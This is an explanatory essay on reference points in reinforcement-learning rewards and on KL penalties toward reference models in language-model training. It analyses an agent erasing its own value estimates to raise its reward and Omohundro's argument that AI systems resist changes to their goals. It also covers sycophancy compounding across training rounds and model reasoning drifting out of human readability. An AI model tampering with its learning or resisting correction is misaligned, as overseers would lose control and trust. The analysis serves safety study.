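The invariance is an instance of potential-based reward shaping, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell introduced in 1999 as a way to give an agent hints without changing its best policy. Cipollone, De Giacomo and colleagues (2023), in *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping*, describe how it works. The designer gives each situation a number called its potential, and adds to every reward

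γ × potential of the new situation − potential of the old one

Over an endless run, these additions cancel except for the potential of the starting situation, which no policy can affect. If m counts as part of the situation, r − m equals the ordinary reward times the fraction above, plus a shaping term with potential m/(1 − γ + γλ).

Shaping still affects how the agent learns. As Cipollone and colleagues note, a Q-learner with shaping makes the same updates as an unshaped one whose initial estimates are raised by the potential. *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2022) extends this idea to neural networks by adding a constant to every reward or subtracting one. At γ = 0.99, for example, subtracting 1 from every reward is like starting every estimate 100 too high, which encourages exploration. In the paper's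 maze, subtracting a constant helped Q-learning find the goal faster than a standard method that gives a bonus for visiting rarely visited places.

### A way out

The robot can now either do a job that gives a reward of 1 per step for ten steps or switch itself off for a reward of 0. Its reference point is 1.5 per step, the reward it is used to. If the reference point stayed there, the job would score 10 × (1 − 1.5) = −5, so the robot would switch itself off.

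Letting the robot get used to the lower reward doesn't help, because m stays above 1 throughout. The table shows discounted totals for γ = 0.9 and λ = 0.1. In the last column, the robot keeps scoring 0 − m after it stops, as it would in an endless task.

| Choice | Ordinary reward | Score if comparison stops at the exit | Score if comparison goes on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch off at once | 0 | 0 | −7.89 |
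| Work ten steps, then switch off | 6.51 | −2.31 | −4.47 |

By switching off, the robot avoids all later comparisons with its old standard of living. Reward shaping has the same weakness, because the added rewards cancel only if the final situation has a potential of zero. Cipollone and colleagues credit Grzes (2017) with the usual remedy, which is to set that final potential to zero. For the robot, this means subtracting m/0.19 from its reward when it switches off, and with that penalty it takes the job.

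Cipollone and colleagues did not do this in their own method, because it removes information about how close a failed attempt came to the goal. If only reaching the goal earns a reward, every failed attempt then has the same total. They let the shaping distort the objective, and they train two learners on the same experience. One learns from the shaped rewards and chooses the actions, while the other learns from the ordinary rewards and supplies the final policy. They prove that the second learner still converges to the best policy. The same arrangement should let an agent explore with a reference-dependent reward and still end up with a policy that maximises the ordinary one.

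A robot used to rewards of 0.5 would take the ten-step job. After a period of high-reward work, the same robot would refuse it, even though it knows as much about the job as before. If this change lasts, it is value drift, and it may well last because a robot that has switched itself off receives no more rewards that could lower its reference point.

Gershman cites experiments in which people preferred payments that rose over time, even when the rising series paid less in total, and he attributes this to a taste for positive prediction errors. The preference could also be partly explained by when people stop counting. Suppose a person is used to 2 and scores each payment by its change from the last. Payments of 1, 2 and 3 score −1 + 1 + 1 = 1, and payments of 3, 2 and 1 score 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. If her pay then returns to 2, that change subtracts 1 from the rising series' score and adds 1 to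 the falling series' score, so both total zero. Comparison alone therefore favours the rising series only if she stops counting when the series ends.

### Losses that count double

The derivation also assumes that a gain cancels a loss of the same size. Suppose losses count double, as in the earlier example of Ana and Ben, and the reference point is the last reward. A job that always pays 5 scores 0 on every step. A job that alternates between 12 and 0 pays 6 on average, but its scores alternate between +12 and −24, which average −6. The agent therefore takes the steady job, which pays 1 less per step on average.

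A slower reference point reduces the penalty without removing it. If m hardly moves, it stays near 6, and the alternating job scores +6 and −12, an average of −3. Over a long run, an agent's gains and losses add up to about the same amount, since its reference point can't keep rising or falling forever. When losses count double, its average score is therefore minus its average loss before doubling. An agent that maximised this average would try only to avoid losses, so it would be indifferent between a steady 5 and a steady 1.

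The agent would also refuse a one-off bonus of 10 on top of a steady reward of 5, because it would score +10 when the bonus arrived and −20 when the bonus ended, for a net of −10.

Kőszegi and Rabin's formula for human preferences weakens this effect by adding the ordinary value of the outcome to the gain or loss. If the gain–loss term has weight η, the alternating job is worth 6 − 6η per step and the steady job is worth 5, so the agent still prefers the steady job whenever η is above one sixth.

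A loss-averse agent that foresees how its reference point will move has a different objective from a reward maximiser, but it has that objective from the start, so the difference isn't value drift.

### Subtracting the agent's own forecast

Instead of an average of past rewards, the reference point can be what the agent expects from the action it has chosen, as in the expectation term of Dubey and colleagues. Subtracting w × Q from the reward makes a Q-learner more short-sighted, as the earlier choice between 4 now and 6 later showed, and a little algebra explains why. Once the estimates have settled, the prediction error averages zero, so

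Q = r − wQ + γ × (best Q in the next situation)

Moving wQ to the left-hand side and dividing by 1 + w gives

Q = r/(1 + w) + γ/(1 + w) × (best Q in the next situation)

Dividing r shrinks all values equally and doesn't affect choices. Dividing γ does affect them, because it lowers the effective discount factor. With w = 1 and γ = 0.99, the effective discount factor is 0.495. A reward of 3 two steps later used to be worth the same as an immediate reward of 3 × 0.99² = 2.94, and is now worth the same as one of 3 × 0.495² = 0.74. The agent therefore now prefers an immediate reward of 1.

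A reference point based on a forecast lowers the agent's reward on every step where it expects a future reward. The further away the future reward is, the more steps this affects. A running average of past rewards doesn't have this effect, because it lowers the agent's reward only for what the agent has already received.

Using one forecast for the whole situation instead of one for each action would make no difference here. The same forecast is harmless as a baseline, because a baseline affects only the update for the action the agent has just taken, whereas anything subtracted from the reward also lowers the value estimates of the situations that led to the current one.

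The effect comes from a detail in how Dubey and colleagues define the term. They compare an immediate reward with an estimate that covers all later reward too, a choice they made in order to model short-sighted expectations. If the extra term were w times the full prediction error, which includes predicted future reward, the total error would be 1 + w times the ordinary one. That only increases the step size. So an agent can learn from its disappointment as well as from its reward without becoming impatient, as long as it compares like with like. (In their simulations, agents with the short-sighted version often learned faster all the same.)

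If a designer switched on this term in an agent that had already learned to wait for larger rewards, the agent's values would drift like those of the robot that stopped waiting for its payoff of 6.

### Agents that can change what they expect

Gershman starts from a different problem, how an agent could choose its own goals. He uses the term "subjective function" for a rule that derives an objective from the agent's internal state. His agent picks a situation as its goal and gets a reward of 1 for being there and 0 elsewhere. An agent that chose the goal with the highest value would keep choosing the nearest easy one, so Gershman's agent looks for the goal with the highest expected sum of prediction errors.

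That sum equals V − V̂, the true value of the starting situation minus the agent's estimate of it. The reason is visible when the sum is written out, with a number for each step:

(r₀ + γV̂₁ − V̂₀) + γ(r₁ + γV̂₂ − V̂₁) + …

The two terms in V̂₁ cancel, as do those in every later estimate, leaving only the discounted rewards and the first estimate. This is potential-based shaping again, with the frozen value estimate as the potential, so it doesn't change how the agent pursues a fixed goal.

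The comparison matters when the agent chooses between goals. Suppose the kitchen has a true value of 0.9, and the robot has learned this exactly. A storeroom has a true value of 0.6, but the robot's estimate is 0.2. The expected surprise is 0 for the kitchen and 0.4 for the storeroom, so the robot goes to the storeroom. Once it has learned the storeroom's value, that surprise is gone too, and the robot looks for another goal.

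Gershman also allows a mixture, with weight α on value and 1 − α on surprise, which simplifies to V − (1 − α)V̂. At α = 0.5, the kitchen scores 0.45 and the storeroom 0.5, so the robot still explores. When its estimate for the storeroom reaches 0.6, the storeroom's score falls to 0.3 and the robot goes back to the kitchen. With any positive weight on value, the robot chooses by value once there is nothing left to learn.

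Gershman compares this with how children play. In an experiment by Chu and Schulz, most children who had to fetch a pencil took one within easy reach. Those invited to make a game of it preferred pencils they had to jump for, choosing an odd goal and then pursuing it efficiently.

Gershman's account of curiosity is harder to test. An agent whose estimates are too high expects bad surprises and avoids information, as some people at risk of Huntington's disease avoid genetic testing. An agent whose estimates are too low expects good surprises and seeks information. Gershman uses this to explain why pigeons chose a 50% chance of food over certain food when a coloured light told them early whether the food was coming. Because the theory can fit either behaviour if researchers assume whichever error suits it, testing it requires independent measurements of what the animal or person expects. There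 is a little evidence of this kind. Pigeons choose the 50% option mainly when the food comes long after the light, which is when Gershman would expect them to underestimate it.

Gershman argues that an agent rewarded by surprise wouldn't benefit from deceiving itself to create more of it. If the agent made everything rewarding, its expectations would catch up and its prediction errors would fall to zero. If it slowed its learning to keep its errors large, it would lose value.

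Neither argument rules out an agent that lowers its own expectations. Suppose the robot earns 5 per step in a job it knows perfectly, so its prediction error is 0. Suppose it can also erase its value estimates before every step, which reduces its reward by 1. It then earns 4, expects 0 and has a prediction error of 4. In the mixed objective, keeping its estimates scores 5α per step and erasing them scores 4, so erasing scores higher when α is below 0.8. The robot does lose value, as Gershman says, but below that threshold it gains more in surprise. If it kept a second copy of its estimates for choosing actions, erasing the first might not reduce its reward at all, and would then score higher for any α below 1.

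Gershman's formula assumes that the agent's estimates, V̂, stay fixed, so an agent that plans with it has no reason to erase them on purpose. But an agent that learns by trial and error from its own surprises could erase them by accident, and the large positive error that follows would make it more likely to do so again. Gershman suggests that people may differ in α, and so in how easily they deceive themselves. He describes the framework as not yet a practical algorithm, so no experiment shows how often such an agent would learn to erase its estimates. The obvious defence is to prevent the agent from tampering with its estimates or the rule that updates them.

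The earlier invariance result has the same gap. It holds because only rewards can move m. If that robot has a way to forget its past rewards, it too will prefer 4 with a short memory to 5 with a long one.

### Learning with aspirations

Economists have studied a simpler learner that repeats actions whose rewards exceed its aspiration level and moves away from those whose rewards fall short. The aspiration level is part of the learning rule, so one might expect it to be as harmless as a baseline.

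Börgers and Sarin (2000), in *Naive Reinforcement Learning with Endogenous Aspirations*, let the aspiration follow the payoffs the learner receives. They found that this can improve the learner's choices in the long run, because it stops the learner from being dissatisfied with even the best option. But it also causes probability matching, which *Probability matching and reinforcement learning* defines as choosing an action as often as it is the best one.

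For example, suppose the left corridor is clear on 70% of days and the right corridor on the other 30%. The robot scores 1 if its corridor is clear and 0 if not. It then moves its probability of choosing that corridor part of the way towards 1 if the score beats the aspiration, or towards 0 if the score falls short, in proportion to the gap. With a fixed aspiration of 1.5, every score falls short, and a robot that learns in small steps settles at going left only about 55% of the time. If the aspiration follows the robot's average score, it goes left about 68% of the time and succeeds on 57% of trips. Going left every day would succeed on 70%.

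A policy-gradient learner with its average reward as the baseline would learn to go left every day. After a failure, the aspiration rule lowers the probability of going left in proportion to that probability, so each failure causes a larger drop as the robot settles on going left. Under the policy-gradient rule, the correction shrinks as the action becomes more likely. Only the policy-gradient rule makes the effect of the reference point cancel on average.

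Gilboa and Schmeidler (1996), in *Case-Based Optimization*, avoid the problem with a learner that remembers every past result. To score an action, the learner subtracts its current aspiration from each payoff that action has given and adds up the differences. It then takes the action with the highest score, where an untried action scores zero. The aspiration is realistic, meaning it moves towards the best average payoff so far, and ambitious, meaning it starts high or occasionally jumps above that average.

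If the left corridor always gives a reward of 4, the right one always gives 6 and the aspiration is 3, a robot that tries left first is satisfied and never tries right. If the aspiration jumps to 5, the total for left becomes negative, so the robot tries right. Its aspiration then climbs towards 6, and the robot keeps going right. But if the aspiration were fixed at 10, each trip would add −6 to the left total or −4 to the right, and the robot would go left 40% of the time forever.

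Gilboa and Schmeidler prove that if the learner's aspiration keeps jumping, even ever more rarely, the learner almost always chooses the best action in the long run, whatever its initial aspiration. A high initial aspiration alone achieves this only with high probability, and how high it has to be depends on the task. They therefore consider the continued jumps more important than a high initial aspiration.

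The theorem treats each action as separate. *Case-based learning with different similarity functions* shows that the theorem generally fails when success with one action also counts in favour of similar ones. People may also not behave as the model predicts. In the laboratory experiments reported in *Aspiration Levels and Exploration-Exploitation*, people with a high aspiration explored less, and more narrowly, when choosing between options with unknown payoffs.

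A target that moves with experience can correct a bias in how an agent takes risks. *Learning to make risk neutral choices in a symmetric world* (DellaVigna and LiCalzi, 2001) describes an agent that picks whichever gamble is most likely to reach its target, and sets the target to its average payoff so far. Suppose it chooses between two gambles with normally distributed payoffs, a safe one with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1, and a risky one with a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 4. With a target of 3, the safe gamble succeeds 98% of the time and the risky one 77%, so the agent picks the safe one. Its average payoff, and therefore its target, then rises towards 5. Once the target passes 4.67, the risky gamble is more likely to reach it, so the agent switches to that gamble, which pays more on average.

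DellaVigna and LiCalzi prove that this happens whenever payoffs are symmetric around their average, but it can fail to happen when they aren't. For example, an agent choosing between a certain 9 and a one-in-ten chance of 100 could take the 9 forever, because a payoff of 9 always meets a target of 9, even though the gamble pays 10 on average.

When two learners interact, their aspirations can change the outcome for both. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Karandikar, Mookherjee and colleagues study players who change their action only if their last payoff fell short of their aspiration (*Evolving Aspirations and Cooperation*, 1998). They prove that if aspirations adjust slowly enough and occasionally shift slightly at random, both players cooperate most of the time.

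Suppose mutual cooperation pays each player 3, mutual defection pays each 1, and a lone defector gets 4 while the other player gets 0. If both players have aspirations of 2, they are content with mutual cooperation but not with mutual defection. If both happen to switch from defection at once, they reach cooperation and stay there. But two players whose aspirations have fallen to 1 could settle for defection. Bendor, Mookherjee and Ray (2001), in *Reinforcement Learning in Repeated Interaction Games*, found that such learners can settle on more than one kind of outcome, depending on their initial aspirations. Players in these models stop looking for something better once their payoffs meet their aspirations, so they can keep cooperating without coming to value cooperation.

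In all these models, the aspiration only guides the search for higher payoffs. *Aspiration-Based Q-Learning* makes the aspiration itself the goal, so its agents try to obtain a given expected reward and no more. Early results were promising for simple repeated choices but fell short in more complex tasks.

### Would an agent resist the change?

An agent that can foresee a shift in its reference point might try to prevent it. Economists have studied a similar problem in people whose tastes change. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, asked whether someone who plans her spending today will follow the plan later if she is free to reconsider and nothing unexpected happens.

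Suppose a person gives a reward a weight of 1 if it comes today, 0.6 if it comes tomorrow and 0.5 if it comes the day after. She can have 2 tomorrow or 3 the day after. Today these are worth 1.2 and 1.5, so she plans to wait. Tomorrow they will be worth 2 and 1.8, and she will take the 2. Strotz proved that she will keep to such plans only if she discounts at a constant rate, as with a fixed discount factor γ. Otherwise she can bind herself in advance, or choose the best plan among those she will follow. Strotz bound himself by taking his salary in twelve instalments instead of nine, even though he could have used the interest.

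He also showed that what a person enjoys may depend on her past consumption in any way, as long as it doesn't depend on the date. A reference point built from past rewards meets this condition. If an agent discounts at a constant rate and correctly foresees how its reference point will move, its later choices will follow its earlier plan, even if that plan includes turning down a windfall to avoid getting used to it.

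If the agent judges the whole future by today's reference point, its plans can conflict with its later choices. Suppose it is used to 5, counts losses double and plans for a choice between a certain 6 and an even chance of 9 or 3.5. The certain 6 scores 1 and the gamble (4 − 3)/2 = 0.5, so it plans to take the 6. If it is used to 10 by the time it chooses, the 6 scores −8 and the gamble −7.5, so it gambles. According to Shefrin (2025), economists who speak of changing utility functions mainly mean either procrastination or this kind of reversal, where people plan which risks to accept and then change their minds.

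Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argued that almost all advanced AI systems will protect their utility functions from change unless their designers counteract this. A system that values paperclips predicts that there will be fewer of them if it stops valuing them, so it judges the change as bad by its current values. Self-Aware Systems' *AGI-08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009) adds that a self-improving system would first want to settle how much weight to give each of its goals, such as playing chess and playing checkers. An agent whose choices change with its reference point might want to hold that point constant for the same reason.

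Whether Omohundro's argument applies depends on where the reference point enters. A baseline isn't part of the objective, so the agent has nothing to protect. If the agent scores r − m, its objective already accounts for changes in m. With γ = 0.9 and λ = 0.1, adding one unit to m lowers the agent's total score by 5.3. It would therefore resist an increase but welcome a cut of the same size, which the argument doesn't predict. The argument does fit an agent with γ = 0.99 that learns its designer is about to subtract the agent's own forecasts from its reward. By its present standard, it would lose 2.94 − 1 = 1.94 each time it chose a reward of 1 now over 3 two steps later.

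Even then, the agent must be able to predict how an update will change its later choices. The Q-learners in most of these examples can't, because they store a value for each action and have no model of their own learning rule. They could learn to block an update only if they happened to take an action that blocked one and then received more reward.

An agent that can make such predictions may still have reasons to let its goals change. Others might treat it better if they knew its goals had changed, for instance because they no longer had anything to threaten it with. *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* calls a person's preferences effectively consistent when she never revises her original plan even though her tastes change, and notes that this can protect her from traders who would otherwise profit from her changes of mind.

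Uncertainty gives an agent a more general reason not to bind itself. Strotz thought people would bind themselves far more often if they knew what they would later want and what choices they would have. Because they don't, they give something up to keep their options open. The same holds for an agent that doesn't know how good its world is. Gilboa and Schmeidler's learner finds the best action only because its aspiration can move. If it wanted high payoffs and understood its own learning rule, it would have good reason to leave its aspiration free.

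## Penalties that tie a model to an earlier version of itself

The reference points so far have all been levels of reward. Developers of language models often also use a frozen earlier copy of the model itself, called the reference model. During training, they subtract a penalty from the reward when the new model's answers depart from what the reference model would probably have written. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) explain in *KTO* that a model trained for reward alone might lose other things its developers want, such as grammatical text.

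### The penalty and its optimum

The penalty is a number β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another:

KL(new, reference) = sum over answers of new probability × log(new probability / reference probability)

Suppose the reference model answers a question with yes or no equally often, and the new model answers yes 90% of the time. With natural logarithms, the divergence is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5) = 0.37. It would be zero if the two models agreed exactly. The order of the models matters, since swapping them gives 0.51.

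Training then maximises

average reward − β × KL(new, reference)

An answer with reward r contributes r − β × log(new probability / reference probability). At the optimum, this quantity is the same for every answer. If it weren't, the model could do better by moving a little probability from an answer where it is low to one where it is high. Solving for the new probability gives

new probability = reference probability × exp(r/β) / constant

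The constant makes the probabilities add up to one, and it cancels when we divide one answer's probability by another's. The new odds between two answers are therefore the old odds times exp(difference in reward / β).

For example, an assistant might flatter the user once for every 1,000 times it answers plainly, and flattery might earn β more reward. After training, the odds of flattery are about 2.7 to 1,000. If flattery earned 7β more, one round of training would bring the odds to about even. So even a fixed reference model holds back only behaviours whose reward advantage is small compared with β.

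### Replacing the reference each round

Training the assistant again with the same rewards and the same reference would change nothing, because it is already at the optimum. But suppose the developer makes the newly trained model the reference for the next round. That round multiplies the probabilities by exp(r/β) again, and after n rounds

new probability = original probability × exp(n × r/β) / constant

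The table shows the odds of flattery to 1,000 plain answers if every round reaches its optimum.

| Rounds | Original reference kept | Reference replaced each round |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 3 | 2.7 | 20 |
| 5 | 2.7 | 148 |
| 7 | 2.7 | 1,097 |
| 10 | 2.7 | 22,026 |

Replacing the reference with the latest model after each round limits how far the model moves in that round, but not how far it moves in total. Running n rounds this way gives the same result as running one round with the original reference and a penalty weight of β/n.

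With a moving reference, the effects of rewards add up even when the rewards differ from round to round, whereas old rewards gradually lose their weight in a running average. Suppose users lose their taste for flattery after seven rounds, so that it earns the same as a plain answer. With the original reference, the next fully solved round takes the odds of flattery back to 1 to 1,000. With a moving reference, the odds stay about even, because the new rewards are equal and the latest reference flatters half the time. A passing fashion among users could become value drift in this way.

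### Why developers replace the reference

In *Scaling Up RL*, a report from NVIDIA, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) describe training a small model with 1.5 billion parameters on mathematics, programming, science, puzzles and following instructions. As training went on, the KL penalty could dominate the training objective, and the updates became smaller. So from time to time they replaced the reference with a recent copy of the model and cleared the optimizer, which keeps running averages of past updates.

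Scores on a set of programming problems fell sharply when the first stage of training was extended without a reset. After a reset, with the other settings unchanged, validation scores kept improving. This is the cleanest comparison in the report, but the reset both replaced the reference and cleared the optimizer, so the comparison can't separate their effects. Several other stages also introduced new data, a changed reward or more answers per prompt. The final gains of 14.7% in mathematics, 13.9% in programming and 54.8% on logic puzzles therefore reflect the whole training recipe. Some of the puzzle gain came from learning to put answers inside the right tags.

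The penalty in this run was tiny, with β = 0.0001 and rewards between 0 and 1. By the formula, a reward advantage of 0.0007 would raise the chance of flattery from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 2 in a single round, if training reached the optimum. Real training stops far short of that. The limited number and size of the model's updates probably did more than the penalty to keep it near its starting point.

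Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025) argue in *Humanline* that as a model changes during training, the standard by which people judge it changes too. They therefore replace the reference with the model from the previous step every k steps. They also limit how much any one token's change in probability can count.

They tested this on Llama-3 8B with a fixed collection of answers from other models. Ordinarily, training on the model's own fresh answers gave a win rate 1.3 to 1.6 times as high as training on such a collection. The new method closed the gap, and most of the improvement came from moving the reference. In mathematics, replacing the reference at every step made the reward collapse, but replacing it every 12 to 24 steps worked well. The experiments support moving the reference as a training technique. They don't test the psychological explanation, because a reward model scored the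 training answers and GPT-4.1 judged the results, leaving no people whose standards could shift.

### KTO and its reference point

KTO, short for Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, builds a reference point from prospect theory into the training of language models. It learns from answers that carry a label of good or bad. For each one, it calculates

gain = log(new probability / reference probability) − z₀

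The reference point z₀ is the KL divergence of the new model from the reference model, which is the average log ratio over the new model's own answers. A good answer has the value σ(β × gain) and a bad answer has the value σ(−β × gain), where σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and is steepest in the middle. The model is trained to increase these values.

Suppose a good answer has become 20 times as likely as it was under the reference model, so its log ratio is 3. If z₀ is 1, the answer counts as a gain of 2. If the model then drifts further from the reference overall and z₀ rises to 3, the same answer counts as a gain of 0. The update for a good answer still always raises its probability, however high z₀ is, whereas a rising average-reward baseline can reverse the direction of an update.

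In KTO, z₀ affects only the size of the push. The push is largest at a gain of 0, and with β = 0.1 it is about a fifth as large at a gain of 30. The training program also treats z₀ as a constant when it calculates an update, so the update does not directly reward the model for lowering it.

The program calculates z₀ from the model's own probabilities, using deliberately mismatched prompts and answers from the same small batch, so z₀ does not estimate what any user expects either. If the coding assistant's user began insisting on tests, the labels on its answers would change, but z₀ would not change to match her standard. KTO also leaves out loss aversion by default. It gives good and bad examples equal weight, whereas the typical person in Tversky and Kahneman's experiments weighted losses 2.25 times as heavily as gains. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that equal or slightly higher total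 weight on the good examples generally worked best.

Removing z₀, the reference point, when training a model based on Mistral-7B lowered its score from 53.5 to 49.5 on a set of school mathematics problems and from 52.6 to 49.0 on a set of difficult reasoning tasks. Its scores on two other benchmarks hardly changed. So the reference point seems to help with learning, at least in this model, but we can't conclude much from this result about whether it helps because people think in terms of a reference point.

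KTO normally keeps its reference model fixed. If a developer replaces it with the current model, every log ratio and z₀ return to 0. Good answers that had almost stopped producing updates then produce full-sized ones again, much as a new pay rise feels like a gain once someone is used to the last one.

### Distance from the start and forgetting

Tying a model to an earlier version of itself is useful only if moving away from that version does damage. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate given answers. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions or the use of software tools, and a robot model on picking up a can, then tested the models' older skills. When the two methods performed equally well on the new task, reinforcement learning preserved the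 older skills much better, although it had no KL penalty.

To find out why, they built a smaller task in which a network has to label handwritten digits. Any even label counts as correct for an even digit, and any odd label for an odd one, so there are many perfect solutions. The network had also learned to recognise clothes, and they measured how much of that it forgot. The KL divergence from the starting model, measured only on the new task, explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 71% in the language models. Changes in the weights predicted forgetting much less well.

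Shenfeld and colleagues then used supervised fine-tuning to train a network on labels that were correct and as close as possible to the starting network's own outputs. This network forgot even less than one trained with reinforcement learning. That makes it more likely that distance from the starting network causes forgetting, or at least that staying close prevents it.

Reinforcement learning keeps a model close to its starting point because the model practises on its own answers. Suppose a model gives one right answer 30% of the time, another right answer 10% of the time and a wrong answer otherwise. Rewarding correctness raises the two right answers in proportion, to 75% and 25%, which is a KL divergence of 0.92 from the starting model. Imitating a teacher who always gives the second right answer produces a divergence of 2.30. Shenfeld and colleagues prove, under some simplifying conditions,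 that policy-gradient training with right-or-wrong rewards ends at the policy closest to the starting model among those that are always right.

The compounding formula gives the same result. After many rounds with a moving reference, only the answers with the highest reward remain, in their original proportions. So repeated training can preserve whatever doesn't affect the reward, but answers with a small, steady reward advantage eventually replace the rest.

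These experiments measured lost skills, not changed values, and a small average distance doesn't guarantee that values are safe. Suppose a model's rate of complying with a dangerous request rises from 1% to 99%, but such requests make up only one prompt in 1,000. If nothing else changes, the average KL divergence is 0.0045, slightly less than if an even choice shifted to 55–45 on every prompt. A developer who watched only the average could easily miss the more serious change. The penalty can also miss such changes, because training applies it only to prompts in the training data.

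### Language drift

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers read this text to check what a model is doing, but it can become strange or unreadable during training. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, study this in models rewarded only for a correct final answer. They define language drift as the model's KL divergence from human language, not from the model's starting point.

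They prove that such training allows unlimited drift, because the reward ignores how the reasoning is written. Supervised fine-tuning limits drift because it pulls the model towards a fixed set of examples. A KL penalty with a fixed reference would also limit it. With rewards between 0 and 1, one round of training, run to its optimum, can divide an answer's probability by at most exp(1/β), so it can add at most 1/β to the drift. If the reference is replaced after each round, the limit rises to n/β after n rounds.

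According to a third theorem, any cap on language drift can be loosened to allow a higher expected reward. Sullivan and Koller conclude that developers may have to choose between readable reasoning and performance. But this measure also counts confidence as drift. Suppose human writers get a problem right 90% of the time. A model that writes ordinary English but is right 99% of the time has a drift of 0.14 from the answers alone, and one that is right 99.9% of the time has a drift of 0.37. Drift grows without limit as the model approaches certainty, even if its wording stays ordinary. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that all the drift in the theorem can come from the answers, but they argue that reasoning which leads to a different answer has changed its meaning. They leave open how much a realistic cap would reduce reward.

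There is some practical evidence of a tradeoff from DeepSeek's R1-Zero, which mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning. A penalty for mixing languages made the text easier to read but lowered performance.

In their own experiments, Sullivan and Koller trained three small models on school mathematics, with five runs per model for each training method. Three other models then read part of each solution, without the question, and guessed its final answer. For Llama and Gemma, solutions were harder to follow after reinforcement learning than after supervised fine-tuning, even when they compared versions with similar accuracy. For Qwen there was almost no difference. Qwen could already solve many of the problems and mainly had to learn to stop after its answer, whereas the other two had to find new ways to solve them.

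This fits with *RL's Razor*, since a model that can succeed with its old habits doesn't need to change much. But only one of the three models fell into that group, and the supervised models had an advantage because they had practised on readable worked solutions. Sullivan and Koller did not test a cap on drift. In Llama and Gemma, models from separate reinforcement-learning runs also found one another's solutions harder to follow than models from separate supervised runs did. Tying a model to its latest version might therefore keep its reasoning readable to that version while the reasoning of both becomes harder for people to follow.

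### Repeating character training

A developer could also use character training, which teaches dispositions such as honesty more than skills, to pull the model back towards a description of how it should behave. In the series of posts *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, Subramani, Arike and colleagues discuss models that do most of their learning on the job, from data that nobody chose with good character in mind. One of the posts, *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, suggests a small amount of character training each day before the updated model goes back into use.

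The post takes the daily schedule from a protocol it credits to Jackson and colleagues in 2026. The source appears to be *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, in which Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe updating Cursor's coding model from user feedback as often as every five hours. They check each version for significant regressions before release, but they describe no character training. The daily dose of character training is a proposal, and there is no evidence yet that it works over months of updates.

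How well it works would depend on how the correction grows as the model drifts. Suppose each day's learning multiplies the odds of flattery by 2.7, as in the earlier example, and character training divides them by 2.5. Flattery still goes from 1 in 1,000 to even odds in about three months. But if the training instead undoes a fifth of the accumulated change in the logarithm of the odds each day, the odds of flattery level off at about 55 to 1,000. Fixed principles and test cases could produce this levelling off, because a model that flatters more often gives the training more to correct. But if the latest version of the model also grades the test cases, its standard may drift along with its behaviour.

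Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) give some reason for optimism in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*. At OpenAI, they trained models on realistic scenarios that called for beneficial traits, and behaviour improved on dozens of benchmarks, including in areas outside the training. The improvements also persisted under adversarial pressure, though that is a different test from months of rewards that favour other behaviour.

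Character training can correct faults that the original model already had, which a KL penalty would tend to preserve, but can miss changes that its scenarios don't bring out. A fixed KL penalty needs no list of faults, but it resists good changes as well as bad ones, so a developer who wants the model to keep learning has a reason to weaken the penalty or move the reference. Neither method removes a harmful note from a model's stored memory. The post favors memories in readable text over unlimited changes to the weights, partly because people can spot harmful changes in text more easily.

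## Simulated agents and users whose reference points move

A KL penalty compares a model with an earlier version of itself. Dubey and colleagues put comparisons into the reward and measured how much simulated agents earned with and without them. They used the optimal reward framework, which Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto proposed in 2009. In this framework, a designer wants an agent to collect as much of a task's own payoff as it can over a limited lifetime, but may give it a different reward to learn from. The designer tries many rewards and keeps the one whose agents collect the most payoff. When Dubey and colleagues apply the framework to people, they treat evolution as the designer.

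### Gridworlds with food

Dubey and colleagues' candidate rewards were weighted mixtures of the three terms in their formula: payoff (Objective), payoff minus estimate (Expect) and payoff minus aspiration ρ (Compare). Each weight ranged from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, giving 1,330 mixtures. They also searched for the best aspiration, step size and share of random moves. All the agents were Q-learners with γ = 0.99 and estimates that started at zero.

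The basic world was a 7 by 7 grid with walls. A food square gave a reward of 1 for every step the agent spent there, two poison squares gave −1, and two sinkholes gave no reward and were hard to leave. In the simplest version, the agent ran for 2,500 steps and could stay at the food once it found it. In another, reaching the food sent the agent to a random square, so it had to learn a route to the food from every square. In a third, the food moved to a different corner every 1,250 steps. A larger 13 by 13 grid made food harder to find.

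The table shows the average payoff over 100 worlds for the best agent of each kind.

| World | Objective only | Expect only | Compare only | Expect + Compare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7, agent can stay at the food | 1,322 | 1,447 | 2,097 | 2,067 |
| 7 × 7, food sends agent elsewhere | 383 | 385 | 772 | 757 |
| 7 × 7, food moves | 840 | 1,483 | 2,669 | 2,846 |
| 13 × 13, food sends agent elsewhere | very low | very low | 103 | 130 |

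The Compare term made a large difference in every world. The benefit of adding Expect when the food moves is less certain. The gain of 177 has a standard error of about 80 if the two sets of runs were independent. The designer also picked the winning mixture from a larger set of candidates using the same 100 worlds that were used to calculate the final scores.

### An aspiration is a high starting estimate

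Dubey and colleagues explain the benefit with a row of four squares with food at the far end. An agent with an aspiration of 0.95 scores −0.95 on the first empty square, so that square now looks worse than the untried one next to it. The agent moves on and soon reaches the food. An agent without an aspiration scores 0 on every empty square, so it wanders because it has no reason to prefer new squares to old ones.

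An ordinary agent would behave exactly the same way if its estimates started at 95 instead of zero. The table compares the two, using a step size of 0.1.

| Estimate | Aspiration of 0.95, starting at 0 | No aspiration, starting at 95 |
|---|---|---|
| Untried square | 0 | 95 |
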